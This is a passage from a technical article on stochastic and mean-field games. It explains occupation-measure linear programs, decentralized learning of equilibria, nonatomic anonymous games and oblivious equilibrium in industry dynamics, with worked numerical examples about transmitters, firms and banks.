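where the right-hand sum runs over all of the player's states and actions, and the subscript i is dropped. The shares must also be nonnegative and add up to 1. The player's best reply maximizes Σ R(s, a) x(s, a) subject to these conditions. Since the others' behavior fixes the numbers R(s, a), both the objective and the conditions are linear in x. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. The strategy is then π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, b), where the sum runs over the actions b available in state s. In a state that the player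 never visits, any action will do.

For the transmitters, suppose a good channel stays good with probability 0.9 and a bad one becomes good with probability 0.15. The share of time with a good channel, g, satisfies the balance equation g = 0.9g + 0.15(1 − g), so g = 0.6 as before. Sending is worth 0.2 on a good channel and −1 on a bad one, so the best choice is x(good, send) = 0.6 and x(bad, send) = 0, for an average payoff of 0.12.

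Limits on average behavior are easy to add. Suppose each transmitter's battery allows it to send in at most 30% of periods. This adds the condition x(good, send) + x(bad, send) ≤ 0.3. Each transmitter now sends in half of the periods in which its channel is good. Since the other transmitter is silent 70% of the time, each attempt earns 3 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.1. Each transmitter's average payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.33, though neither would have accepted the limit if it applied only to itself.

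*A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria of some constrained stochastic games* (Singh and Hemachandra, 2012) studies games with such limits, building on a 2008 paper by Altman and colleagues. Even with these limits, a player gains nothing by remembering their own past when everyone else's strategy is stationary.

### Why an equilibrium exists

If each player chooses an occupation measure once and for all, the stochastic game becomes a one-shot game. Any weighted average of two feasible occupation measures is also feasible, and each player's payoff is linear in their own choice and continuous in the others'. Etesami applies a 1965 theorem by Rosen, which guarantees an equilibrium in such a game. The theorem holds because each player's best replies form a convex set, and these sets change regularly enough with the others' choices for a fixed-point theorem to apply.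 At a fixed point, each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices. Converting the occupation measures back into strategies gives a stationary equilibrium of the original game.

When players face limits that depend on what the others do, Altman and colleagues' proof also requires every player to have some strategy that meets their limits with room to spare, whatever the others do. Without this condition, a small change in the others' behavior could leave a player with no permitted strategy.

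To find an equilibrium, Singh and Hemachandra add up how much each player could reduce their own cost by switching alone to a best reply. This total is never negative and is zero exactly at an equilibrium. They use the duals of the players' linear programs to write the search for a zero as a single minimization problem. In a small example, player 2 leaves one state with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.25. By the balance equation, player 2 spends 29.4% of the time in the first state and 70.6% in the second, which matches the shares Singh and Hemachandra report at equilibrium.

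Larger cases can be much harder, because the total can have local minima above zero. For two players with opposed interests whose limits don't depend on each other, the problem splits into ordinary linear programs, but this doesn't work in general. If every player has only one own state, an occupation measure is just the probabilities of choosing each action, and the game is an ordinary one-shot game. Finding a stationary equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. That problem is PPAD-hard, and computer scientists do not expect a fast method that works for every game.

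### Why players must not see their payoffs

The players discussed so far cannot see their own payoffs. Singh and Hemachandra assume this explicitly, because a player could otherwise use payoffs to estimate the others' states and actions.

The transmitters show what would go wrong. Suppose both send whenever their channel is good, and player 1 sends on a good channel and loses 1. Player 2 must have sent too, so player 2's channel was good, and it will be good again next period with probability 0.9. If player 1 sends again, the expected payoff is 3 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.7, so it is better to wait. After a success, player 2's channel must have been bad, and sending again on a good channel earns 3 × 0.85 − 1 = 1.55. A player who sees payoffs can therefore do better than sending on every good channel, and the equilibrium breaks down. The player now needs a belief about the other's channel as well as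 their own state. (Seeing the other's actions would have a similar effect.)

The assumption that players see only their own state is a strong one for real transmitters, which usually detect whether a message arrived. It is more reasonable when players learn only their total payoff, long after making the choices that produced it.

### Learning an equilibrium

Players who don't know the payoff functions cannot solve these linear programs, so they need feedback to learn from. Three papers let them see their realized payoffs, but still not the others' states or actions. The papers compare each player's results only with what that player would have earned with other stationary strategies. At their equilibria, a player could still gain from more complicated behavior, such as waiting after a collision.

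In Etesami's 2022 method, players know their own transition probabilities and play in episodes, keeping to one strategy within each. They first wait for the chains to settle, then play until everyone has visited all of their own states, noting the payoff on the first visit to each. They divide this payoff by the probability with which they chose the action, which gives a nearly unbiased estimate of R(s, a). For example, a transmitter that sends only half the time when its channel is good doubles the payoffs from sending, to make up for the episodes in which it stayed silent. Players then shift their occupation measures toward the more profitable states and actions, but keep every state-action pair above a small minimum frequency to keep exploring.

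Qin and Etesami (2023), in *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games*, drop the assumption that players know their own transition probabilities. Each player counts their own transitions and keeps a set of transition probabilities consistent with the counts. This set shrinks as data accumulate, and the player can choose any occupation measure feasible for some member of it. Players still need a signal that everyone has finished the episode, unless they accept a small additional error.

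Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, uses neither episodes nor signals. Players update their strategies every period, which makes the feedback harder to interpret because the other players' current states partly reflect strategies they have since changed. The proof compares actual play with what would have happened if everyone had held their strategies fixed from a short time earlier. Strategies change slowly enough that the two stay close while the chains under fixed strategies approach their long-run frequencies. Players also revise their set of plausible transition probabilities only when the number of times they have taken some action in some state reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so these disruptive revisions become rare.

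The guarantees depend on the payoffs. A player's regret is how much higher their average payoff would have been under the best fixed stationary strategy, given how the others played. An equilibrium is called stable here if, at every other profile, the amounts each player would gain by switching alone to their equilibrium strategy add up to more than zero.

| | Etesami (2022) | Qin and Etesami | Etesami (2026) |
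|---|---|---|---|
| Own transition probabilities | Known | Learned | Learned |
| Strategies change | After each episode | After each episode | Every period |
| Signal between players | At the end of each episode | At the end of each episode | None |
| Any payoffs | Low regret after polynomially many episodes | Low regret after polynomially many episodes | Regret of order 1/√T after T periods, up to logarithmic factors |
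| Stable equilibrium | Play keeps returning close to it, if it is strongly stable | Strategies converge to an ε-equilibrium | Strategies converge to an ε-equilibrium |

When the players have low regret, their play over time approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single strategy. They may not have reached a Nash equilibrium, since their strategies may keep changing. The 2022 method gives a stronger result when a weighted sum of the players' payoffs is concave and each player's payoff is convex in the others' choices. In such games, the average of the occupation measures over time is an ε-equilibrium after polynomially many episodes. All two-player games with opposed interests meet this condition.

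Stability is a demanding condition, sufficient for convergence but not necessary. If the transmitters could send only on good channels, their equilibrium would be stable, because sending more often would always raise the sender's payoff. But suppose they can also send on bad channels, and that player 1 never sends while player 2 always does. Switching to the equilibrium strategy would lower player 1's payoff by 0.6 a period and raise player 2's by only 0.4, so the condition fails. The players could still learn the equilibrium, because sending on a bad channel always lowers the sender's payoff and they would gradually stop doing it.

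The time all three methods need depends on the size of each player's own chain, not on the number of combinations of everyone's states, which grows exponentially with the number of players. It can still be very long. Etesami's 2022 simulations had two or five households with batteries holding up to seven units, and average payoffs leveled off within about 2,000 episodes. But each episode lasted at least 500 days, so 2,000 episodes would take over 2,700 years. The 2026 regret bound applies only once T exceeds a threshold that depends on the chains and the minimum frequency. For the transmitters with persistent channels and a minimum of 5% for each combination of state and action, this threshold is more than six trillion periods. Such worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, but they give little assurance that real players would learn an equilibrium in a useful amount of time.

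## Many players: when everyone can predict the population

In the pricing game, firms affect one another's inventories, so a firm that sees only its own stock would normally need beliefs about its rivals. But if thousands of firms compete, no single rival has much effect, so a firm only needs to know what the market as a whole is doing. Under some conditions, the firm can work this out in advance.

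### A continuum of players

Jovanovic and Rosenthal (1986), in *Anonymous Sequential Games*, studied the limiting case, a nonatomic game, in which the players form a continuum and each is too small to affect the population distribution. Each player has their own state, which changes partly by chance. The game is anonymous, meaning that a player's payoff and next state depend on other players only through the share of players in each combination of state and action.

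Yang builds on the same game. Suppose that in period t everyone follows the rule πₜ(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in own state s. If a share μₜ(s) of the players start the period in state s, then the share who are in state s and take action a is

τₜ(s, a) = μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s).

A player who takes action a in state s moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, τₜ), which can depend on what everyone else is doing. The shares in the next period are therefore

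μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ τₜ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a, τₜ),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Each player's future is still uncertain, but the population's is not. Anyone who knows the initial distribution μ₁ and the common rule can calculate μ₂, then μ₃, and so on.

The last formula treats each player's probability of reaching a state as the share of players who reach it. This step is natural for a continuum of players, but it needs some justification. Yang first made it part of the definition of the game. *Analysis of Markovian Competitive Situations using Nonatomic Games* (Yang, 2016), a later paper that allows more general states and actions, justifies it with a law of large numbers for a continuum.

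No single player can change the population's path, so a player who deviates from the rule still faces the same path. The rule is an equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating from it in any state or period, given the path that the rule produces. Yang reports that Jovanovic and Rosenthal proved that an equilibrium exists if payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous and the sets of states and actions are compact, as all finite sets are. Their equilibrium is a sequence of distributions τ₁, τ₂, … in which almost every player takes a best action and each distribution leads to the next.

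### A market with a predictable size

Suppose each firm in a large market is either active or idle, and m is the active share. An active firm earns 1 − m in the current period, and competition makes it idle in the next with probability 0.2 + 0.4m. An idle firm can pay 0.1 to try to become active, which works with probability 0.3. If every idle firm tries, the next active share is

m′ = m(0.8 − 0.4m) + 0.3(1 − m) = 0.3 + 0.5m − 0.4m².

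If half the firms are active at first, the share falls to 0.45 and then to 0.444, and it settles at about 0.443.

This path is an equilibrium if idle firms want to try to enter. Let δ be 0.9. The formula never gives a next share above 0.457, so a firm that is active next period will earn at least 0.54. It will also save the 0.1 that an idle firm spends on trying, and it will have a better chance of being active later. Being active next period is therefore worth at least 0.64 more than being idle. An attempt to enter is worth at least 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.64 ≈ 0.17, which is more than the 0.1 it costs.

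A firm can work all this out without observing any competitor. It needs to know the initial share, the transition probabilities, the payoffs and the rule that the others follow. If these are common knowledge, the whole path of the population is also common knowledge before the first period begins.

Yang points out that players in such a game ignore two kinds of information for different reasons. They ignore past play, as players can in smaller games, because the game is Markovian and nobody else reacts to the past. Other players' present states do affect payoffs. If the active share were 0.9 instead of 0.45, an active firm would earn 0.1 instead of 0.55. The only reason firms don't look at the share is that they already know it.

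The equilibrium rule can depend on the date. For instance, firms that cannot restock may set different prices early and late in a season because the distribution of inventories changes. Many economists simplify further by considering only populations whose distribution no longer changes. *Mean Field Equilibrium* (Light and Weintraub, 2020) defines a mean field equilibrium as one in which each player chooses a best strategy assuming that the population distribution is constant, and these strategies do keep it constant. In the example, this is the equilibrium with an active share of 0.443.

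The name comes from physics, where the average behavior of a large system is often easier to describe than that of its parts. Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, argue that the concept is also more plausible than Markov perfect equilibrium in large games, since it is hard to believe that players keep track of exactly what each of many others is doing. But Yang warns against using a constant distribution for problems such as a clearance sale, in which inventories can only fall. (The wider literature on mean field games also covers populations that change over time.)

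### From a continuum to n players

Real populations are finite, so luck does not average out completely. Suppose 50 of 100 firms are active. On average, 30 of them stay active and 15 idle firms join them. The variance of the next number of active firms is 50 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 22.5, so the standard deviation of the active share is √22.5/100, or about 0.047. With 10,000 firms, half of them active, it is about 0.0047.

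In this example, these errors fade over time rather than build up. Near 0.443, if the active share is 0.01 too high in one period, it is only about 0.0015 too high in the next. Yang's Theorem 1 covers the general case for any fixed number of periods. It assumes that a small change in the population distribution τ causes only a small change in a player's transition probabilities, uniformly across the player's own states and actions. If the players' initial states resemble random draws from μ₁ and everyone follows the same rule, then for any ε above 0 and a large enough n, the distribution in each period is within ε of the predicted one with probability above 1 − ε.

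Theorem 2 concerns incentives, and it requires the same kind of continuity for payoffs. Otherwise, a firm whose profit drops sharply once the active share passes 0.45 could badly misjudge its payoff even in a huge market. With both assumptions, an equilibrium of the nonatomic game is an ε-equilibrium of the game with n players when n is large enough. Players calculate expected payoffs by averaging over the states that the other players might be in. They can use what Yang calls the "lazy" approach and treat those states as independent draws from the predicted distribution, or they can use the exact distribution that n players generate by following the rule.

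Theorem 3 allows players to learn from their own states, provided that there are only finitely many possible states. This is difficult because a population can be very likely to stay near its predicted path and still look quite different to one of its members. Suppose that with probability 1/n all firms except firm 1 are idle, and that firm 1 is active only when this happens. In a large market, an outsider can be confident in the prediction, but if firm 1 is active, it knows that the prediction is wrong.

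Symmetry rules out such cases. If the firms draw their initial states from the same distribution and follow the same rule, they are interchangeable, so each is active in the second period with probability close to 0.45. Suppose the population strays far from its path with probability 0.001. A firm that is active should then put this probability at no more than about 0.001/0.45, or 0.002. Even a player who fully applies Bayes' rule therefore has little reason to abandon the nonatomic equilibrium.

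Theorem 4 extends the result to games that go on forever. It shows that if the population distribution is constant in an equilibrium of the nonatomic game, the rule players follow in that equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the n-player game when n is large. Because of discounting, payoffs far in the future hardly count, so players' incentives depend almost entirely on a limited number of periods.

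None of the four theorems gives a rate of convergence, so they do not show how many players are enough in a particular market.

### A player who watches the others

Yang's definition of an ε-equilibrium compares the common rule only with other rules that depend on a player's own state and the date. It leaves out rules that respond to how many competitors are active. Yang nonetheless concludes that how much players can observe makes no difference in a large game. That conclusion needs a further argument, because a player who observes the others can choose a different action for each distribution of their states, while an own-state rule has to work on average across all of them.

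A side bet shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that in the second period, each firm can bet that the active share is at most 0.45, winning 1 if it is and losing 1 if it is not. The bet does not affect any firm's state. In the nonatomic game, the share is exactly 0.45, so every firm bets. With a large but finite number of firms, the share is above 0.45 about half the time, so the expected payoff from betting is close to zero. A firm that always bets can therefore gain almost nothing by switching to another rule based only on its own state. But a firm that could see the share would bet only when it would win, and would earn about 0.5 on average, however many firms there were.

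The payoff from this bet jumps at 0.45, which Yang's continuity assumption forbids. If there are finitely many states, actions and periods, the continuity assumptions imply that a player gains little by watching. Suppose everyone except the watcher follows the rule. Given the current states, the others choose their actions independently, and given those actions, they draw their next states independently. When n is large, the shares of these players in each state and choosing each action therefore vary little around their expected values. The watcher is one player in n, so no strategy lets the watcher shift those expected values much. With high probability, the population therefore stays close to its predicted path in every period.

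While the population stays close to its predicted path, the watcher's payoffs and transition probabilities are almost the same as in the nonatomic game. Players know the path in that game in advance, so each faces a Markov decision process in which only the date and the player's own state matter. Watching can bring a large gain only if the population strays far from its path. Because this is rare and payoffs are bounded, the average gain from watching is small.

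When payoffs are smooth, the value of watching can shrink faster than the population's fluctuations. Suppose a supplier guesses the active share in the second period and loses the square of the error. If the supplier always guesses 0.45, the average loss is the variance of the share, which is 0.00225 with 100 firms and 0.0000225 with 10,000. Watching could save at most this amount. With 100 times as many firms, the typical fluctuation is 10 times smaller, but the value of seeing it is 100 times smaller.

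*Linear quadratic mean field games* (2021) proves a result of this kind for games in which states respond linearly to actions and costs are quadratic. If every other player uses only their own state and the predicted path, a player who can see everyone's state gains at most an amount proportional to 1/N by deviating, where N is the number of players. *Linear Quadratic Mean-Field Games with Communication Constraints* (2022) shows that the possible gain goes to zero as the population grows, even when the deviating player can use information about everyone. A player with less information cannot gain more, so a limit on a fully informed player's gain also applies to less informed players.

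*Approximate Nash Equilibria in Partially Observed Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interactions* (2017) treats this test as unnecessary and considers only deviators with local information, on the grounds that this covers the cases that matter in practice. That is reasonable if players can't observe one another. But it leaves open whether a player who could observe the others would benefit from doing so, which a firm deciding whether to gather data on its competitors would want to know.

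### Shocks that hit everyone

Having many players averages out only luck that is independent across players. A recession or a jump in oil prices affects many firms at once, so adding more firms does not make its effect easier to predict. Light and Weintraub exclude such common shocks by assumption, as do Jovanovic and Rosenthal.

Suppose that an attempt to enter the market succeeds with probability 0.5 in a boom and 0.1 in a slump. The two are equally likely in each period, and idle firms must decide whether to try before they know which it will be. Trying is still worth the cost. If half the firms are active at first, the next active share is 0.55 after a boom and 0.35 after a slump. Its average is 0.45, as before, but its standard deviation is 0.1 even with infinitely many firms. After another period, there are four possibilities:

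| Shocks so far | Active share |
|---|---|
| Boom, boom | 0.544 |
| Boom, slump | 0.364 |
| Slump, boom | 0.556 |
| Slump, slump | 0.296 |

If everyone sees the shocks, firms still do not need to observe one another. In *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Bergin and Bernhardt (1989) extended Jovanovic and Rosenthal's existence theorem to this case. They separated the common shocks from each player's individual luck, which still averages out once the shocks are known. A firm that knows there was a boom and then a slump can calculate that the active share is 0.364. However, it now has to keep track of the shocks, and its strategy becomes a plan for every sequence of shocks instead of a single schedule fixed before play begins.

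The past therefore matters again, but only as evidence about the present. A firm that knew the current active share could ignore the earlier shocks. Bergin and Bernhardt (1995), in *Anonymous Sequential Games*, allow a continuous range of shocks and ask when such a summary can replace the full history. If the environment is stationary and the shocks follow a Markov process, any equilibrium payoffs can also be achieved in an equilibrium that depends only on the current population distribution, the current shock and the future payoffs that each type of player expects. Including these expected payoffs in the state makes behavior hard to determine. Bergin and Bernhardt also show that, in a version of the model without explicit shocks, stronger continuity assumptions guarantee an equilibrium in which the population distribution is the only shared state.

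Firms that cannot see the shocks can still learn about them from their own state transitions. In the example, a firm that has just entered should assign probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6 to a boom, so it expects an active share of about 0.517. A firm that was already active and stayed active learns nothing about the shock, because its chance of staying active was 0.6 in either case, so it expects a share of 0.45. Both firms are now in the same state but have different beliefs about the market because their pasts differ. A rule that depends only on a firm's current state does not use this information.

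Bergin and Bernhardt note that when firms face common shocks, finding a cheaper way to produce can lower a firm's expected profits. If the firm's success makes it more likely that its competitors have succeeded too, it could lose more from tougher competition than it gains from lower costs.

### An unknown starting point

Players also cannot predict the population's path if they do not know where it starts. Suppose the initial active share is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, and firms see only their own states. An active firm should believe that the share is 0.9 with probability 0.9, so it expects a share of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and expects to earn only 0.18 in the first period. An idle firm expects a share of 0.18. Before firms learn their own states, the expected share is 0.5, but an active firm would earn 0.5 if it knew that exactly half the firms were active.

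Hellwig (2019), in *Incomplete-Information Games in Large Populations with Anonymity*, gives a general framework for such situations. If each player regards the others as interchangeable and cares only about the distribution of their types, then only the player's beliefs about that distribution, which Hellwig calls macro beliefs, matter strategically. Players still don't need to know who is active and who is idle, but they may disagree about how many are active.

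This disagreement need not change what they do. In the example without common shocks, trying to enter is worthwhile whatever the initial share, so idle firms make the same choice as before. Their uncertainty also disappears quickly:

| Period | Active share if it starts at 0.9 | Active share if it starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.346 |
| 3 | 0.440 | 0.425 |
| 4 | 0.443 | 0.440 |

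In a market where firms rarely enter or leave, the initial share would matter for much longer, and firms might want to learn it. In *Mean field games with option to buy information* (2026), players can pay to become informed, which divides the population into informed and uninformed players.

Players who know the initial distribution also need to know which rule the others follow to predict the path. Knowing the rule is easiest when there is only one equilibrium. Light and Weintraub show that, under some further technical conditions, a mean field equilibrium is unique if players are more likely to reach a high state when their own current state is higher, and less likely to do so when the others' states are higher. The market in the example fits this pattern because an active firm is always more likely than an idle one to be active next period, and active firms are more likely to drop out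 when there are more of them.

When players want to do what others do, there can be several equilibria. Adlakha and Johari's examples include computer owners who invest in security. Investing may be more worthwhile if other owners invest too, since an infected machine can infect the rest of the network. There may then be one equilibrium with high security and another with low, and an owner who knows all the payoffs still can't tell which to expect.

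Observing the population can help determine which equilibrium players reach, even if they no longer need to observe it once they are there. Adlakha and Johari describe a learning process in which, in every period, players see the current population distribution, assume that it will last, and choose the best strategy for it. If everyone starts in the lowest state, play converges to the lowest equilibrium in which players' strategies are nondecreasing in their own states, and if everyone starts in the highest state, it converges to the highest such equilibrium.

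### Partial sight and no memory

Players who see only a noisy signal of a changing environment can normally improve their estimates by remembering earlier signals. *Partially Observed Mean Field Games Without Perfect Recall* (Zhang, Zhang and Yao, 2026) studies large games in which players cannot remember earlier signals. A player's action can depend only on the time and the signal's current value. But the population distribution depends on the signal's whole history, because earlier signals affected earlier actions, so players with no memory cannot reconstruct it.

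Zhang and colleagues prove that such games can still have an equilibrium. They look for a joint probability distribution of states, signals and population distributions that reproduces itself when every player makes the best use of the current signal. The proof needs strong stability conditions, including that small changes in the signals do not greatly change the population distribution that the signal history implies.

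They also work through an example in which many banks borrow and lend reserves. A hidden pressure on liquidity affects the cost of borrowing and gradually fades. All the banks see the same signal, which adds up the pressure over time, plus noise. Zhang and colleagues compare banks that remember the whole path of the signal with banks that know only its current level:

| | With memory | Without memory |
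|---|---|---|
| Typical error in estimating the pressure | 1.131 | 1.140 |
| Average cost | −0.031 | 1.785 |

When the banks lose their memory, their estimates of the hidden pressure hardly change, but the banks end up much worse off. Their borrowing also changes considerably, with a root-mean-square difference of 1.066 between the cases with and without memory.

The formulas for the banks' behavior suggest why. A bank with memory bases its borrowing on its estimate of the pressure and on the average level of reserves. It can work out that average from past signals because it knows how banks respond to them, so it can correct reserves that have drifted too far from their target. A bank without memory does not know how much it and the other banks have already borrowed. The Markovian argument for ignoring the past assumes that players know the current state, but here the past is their main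 evidence of it.

The costs are averages over 8,000 simulated runs with one set of parameters, so the size of the effect could be quite different in other markets. Zhang and colleagues also leave finite populations to future work. No counterpart to Yang's theorems yet shows that a large but finite group of forgetful banks would be close to this equilibrium.

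## How well ignoring competitors works in finite markets

The large-population results show that players lose little by ignoring one another once there are enough of them, but they don't show how many are enough. Real markets also contain firms of very different sizes, and firms enter and leave. For such markets, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008) proposed the concept of oblivious equilibrium in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*. Each firm's strategy depends on its own state and the long-run average state of the industry, and ignores current information about competitors. As in a mean field equilibrium, each strategy is a best reply to that average, and the strategies together produce it.

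The model follows a 1995 paper by Ericson and Pakes. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan write in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) that this paper's framework covers most empirical applications of dynamic games to industries. A firm's state is a whole number, such as the quality of its product. Its profit in each period depends on its own quality and on how many competitors have each quality level. The firm can invest to improve its quality, though the investment may fail, or leave the market for a sell-off payment. New firms can enter at a fixed cost.

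In a Markov perfect equilibrium of this game, a firm's strategy specifies a decision for every possible industry state. There are about 2.8 quadrillion ways to spread 20 firms over 40 quality levels, and Weintraub and colleagues calculate that storing the strategy would take more than 20 million gigabytes. An oblivious strategy needs only 40 entries, however many firms there are.

### Computing the equilibrium

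Firms' decisions depend on the long-run average, which itself depends on those decisions. The usual way to find an equilibrium is to guess the average, solve one firm's problem, work out the average that its solution implies, and repeat.

Suppose a fixed number of firms each have either high or low quality, and h is the share of a firm's competitors with high quality. A high-quality firm earns 1 − h and drops to low quality with probability 0.2. A low-quality firm earns nothing, but it can pay 2p² to become a high-quality firm in the next period with probability p. The discount factor is 0.9. If a low-quality firm expects h to stay at 0.5 forever, its best choice is p = 0.278. If every firm does the same, the long-run share with high quality is p/(p + 0.2) = 0.581, so the guess was too low. The next rounds go as follows:

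| Guess for h | Best p for one firm | Share that p produces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.278 | 0.581 |
| 0.581 | 0.242 | 0.548 |
| 0.548 | 0.257 | 0.563 |
| 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.556 |

The guesses settle at 0.558, with p = 0.253. They overshoot along the way because firms invest less when they expect more competition.

When firms can enter and exit, the algorithm must also find the entry rate. The one in Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2010), *Computational Methods for Oblivious Equilibrium*, starts with one entry rate that is too low and one that is too high, and tries the midpoint. For this rate, it runs a loop like the one above, but moves the firms' strategy only part of the way toward the new best reply in each round, which speeds up convergence. The average number of firms at each quality level is the entry rate multiplied by the average time a firm spends there. If five firms enter each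 year and each spends an average of two years at level 10, there are ten firms at that level on average.

The algorithm then compares the value of entering with its cost. If entering is worth more than it costs, the entry rate must be higher than the midpoint, which becomes the new lower limit. Otherwise the midpoint becomes the new upper limit. The search ends when an entrant can expect to break even. Weintraub and colleagues have no proof that it always ends, but in their experiments it never took more than 30 seconds.

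### The approximation theorem

Yang's definition of an ε-equilibrium compared a rule only with other rules that ignore competitors. Weintraub and colleagues use a stricter test. Let V(x, s | μ′) be the value of a firm in own state x, when the industry state is s, the firm follows strategy μ′ and everyone else follows the oblivious strategy μ. Their theorem gives conditions under which, as the market grows,

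E[max over μ′ of V(x, s | μ′) − V(x, s | μ)] → 0

for every own state x. Here μ′ can be any strategy that uses the firm's own state and the full, current industry state. The deviating firm can therefore track every competitor. Memory would not help it further, because its competitors do not react to the past.

The expectation is an average over the industry states that occur in the long run. An oblivious firm may make poor decisions in an unusual state, but such states are rare enough to have little effect on the average. For the same reason, the theorem is of little use for analyzing a market that has just been through a merger or a change of policy. Oblivious equilibria also cannot represent tacit collusion, in which firms hold back because competitors would notice and respond if they did not.

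The theorem requires more than a growing number of firms. Suppose n small firms and one dominant firm compete for total spending of n, which is divided in proportion to each firm's weight. Each small firm has a weight of 1, and the dominant firm has a weight of n/2 when it is weak and 3n/2 when it is strong. However large n is, a small firm earns 1/1.5 = 0.67 when the dominant firm is weak and 1/2.5 = 0.4 when it is strong. As n grows, the share of firms at each quality level becomes easy to predict, because the dominant firm is only one of n + 1. A small firm's profit remains hard to predict without knowing the dominant firm's state, so the small firm may want to know that state before it invests. Weintraub and colleagues give Microsoft's position in the software industry as a real example.

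They rule out such cases with a light-tail condition. Let g(x) be the largest proportional effect on any firm's profit, per unit change in the fraction of firms at quality level x. For every ε above 0, there must be a level z such that

E[g(x) · 1{x > z}] ≤ ε

in markets of every size, where x is the quality of a randomly chosen firm and 1{x > z} equals 1 if x is above z and 0 otherwise. In other words, very influential firms must be rare enough that their expected influence is small. The dominant firm in the example fails this test. Its share of the population shrinks like 1/n, but its influence per unit of that share grows like n, so the product does not vanish.

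The condition is easier to interpret in the logit model, a standard model of demand in which each consumer buys at most one product. When consumers care only moderately about quality, the condition holds if firms' average quality stays below some limit as the market grows. Firms can therefore be quite unequal. For example, a log-normal distribution satisfies the condition if its parameters stay bounded. A Pareto distribution with parameter 1 does not, because extremely large firms are common enough to make its mean infinite.

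The theorem also requires profits to vary smoothly with the industry state and excludes shocks that hit all firms. *Industry Dynamics* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2010) shows that, under a similar light-tail condition, oblivious equilibria approach the equilibria of a model with infinitely many firms.

### What a firm would pay to look

The argument behind the theorem also limits the gain from watching competitors in a particular market. Imagine a market that always stays at its average state s̃. Watching would be useless there, so the oblivious strategy would be the best strategy of any kind. In the real market, a firm that watches can do better only because actual profits π(x, s) differ from the predicted profits π(x, s̃). These differences can raise what the watching firm earns and lower what an oblivious firm earns, so they count twice. The average gain from watching is at most

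2/(1 − δ) × E[max over x of |π(x, s) − π(x, s̃)|].

A researcher can estimate this bound by simulating the oblivious equilibrium, without computing either the Markov perfect equilibrium or the watching firm's best strategy. On average, a firm should pay no more than this bound for a permanent view of all its competitors, as long as they remain oblivious. Weintraub and colleagues suggest that oblivious equilibrium may describe firms' actual behavior well if watching competitors costs more than it is worth.

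The bound can be far too high. Suppose a firm in the high- and low-quality example has 100 competitors. The share of competitors with high quality typically differs from 0.558 by about 0.04, so the bound is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, while the average firm is worth 1.9. A tighter bound in the 2010 paper, which counts only differences that raise profits when profits are correct on average, is about 0.2. The true gain from watching is about 0.0006. When few competitors have high quality, a high-quality firm earns more whether or not it is watching. Watching helps only by letting the firm adjust its investment, and its best investment hardly changes.

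### How many firms are enough

In their computational study, Weintraub and colleagues used a logit model in which firms set prices and invest in quality. They compared a market where quality matters little to consumers with one where it matters more. Raising a firm's quality from level 10 to level 20 increases its profit by 7% in the first and 40% in the second. (Investment was also more expensive in the second market.) They then increased the size of each market until the bound on the gain from watching fell to 2% of the firm's value:

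| Entry and exit | Firms needed, quality matters little | Firms needed, quality matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entrants varies randomly | 250 | 700 |
| Number of entrants nearly fixed | 125 | 350 |
| No entry or exit | 5 or fewer | 20 |

Much of the difference comes from fluctuations in the number of firms. With random entry, this number follows a Poisson distribution, so if it averages 250, its standard deviation is about 16. Without entry and exit, only the firms' qualities fluctuate.

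The number of firms needed can vary even more between industries. Weintraub and colleagues mention one example where the approximation works well even though the four largest firms hold nearly the whole market, and another where it needs more than a thousand firms. Market concentration does not matter much if a competitor's improvement barely affects a firm's profit.

A small gain from watching does not guarantee that the oblivious equilibrium resembles the Markov perfect one. The 2010 study compared the two directly in markets with four firms, 15 quality levels and no entry or exit, which are small enough to solve exactly. Three of the ten cases show how the results vary:

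| | Quality matters very little, cheap investment | Quality matters a lot, cheap investment | Quality matters moderately, expensive investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the gain from watching | 0.14% | 30.8% | 3.0% |
| Actual gain from watching | 0.08% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Difference in average investment | 0.3% | 2.2% | 21% |
| Difference in the largest firm's share | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11.6% |

In the second case, the two equilibria are nearly the same even though the bound is large. In the third, a single firm would gain only 0.3% by watching its competitors, yet firms invest 21% less in the oblivious equilibrium than when they all watch one another. The bound applies to a single firm that starts to watch while the others carry on as before. When all firms watch, each one also has to consider how its competitors will respond to its investment, which can change what everyone does. Weintraub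 and colleagues point out that investment is low in this case, so the absolute difference is small (0.133 compared with 0.168). When the bound was below 1%, the differences were much smaller, at most about 4% for investment.

### Common shocks and unusual starting points

If demand rises and falls across a whole industry, the industry's average state is a poor guide to its current state. Weintraub and colleagues therefore let firms base their decisions on recent shocks as well as their own state. In their example, demand is 20% below normal, normal or 20% above normal, and it tends to persist. The industry has about 113 firms on average.

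If firms use only the current level of demand, new firms enter only when demand is high, at a rate of 17.3 per period. If firms predict the industry state from the last three levels, entry is fastest when demand has just improved. The entry rate is 14.4 when demand has risen from normal to high, but only 4.6 when it has been high for two periods, because many competitors have already entered. Using three levels lowers the bound on the gain from watching competitors to about 5% and hardly changes the average number of firms.

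A market may also start far from its average. Suppose 90% of the firms in the earlier example begin with high quality, perhaps because of a subsidy that has just ended. If low-quality firms keep p at 0.253, the high-quality share falls to 75% in the next period, then to 66% and 61%. Firms that relied on the long-run average would expect a high-quality firm to earn 0.44 in the first period, but it would earn 0.1.

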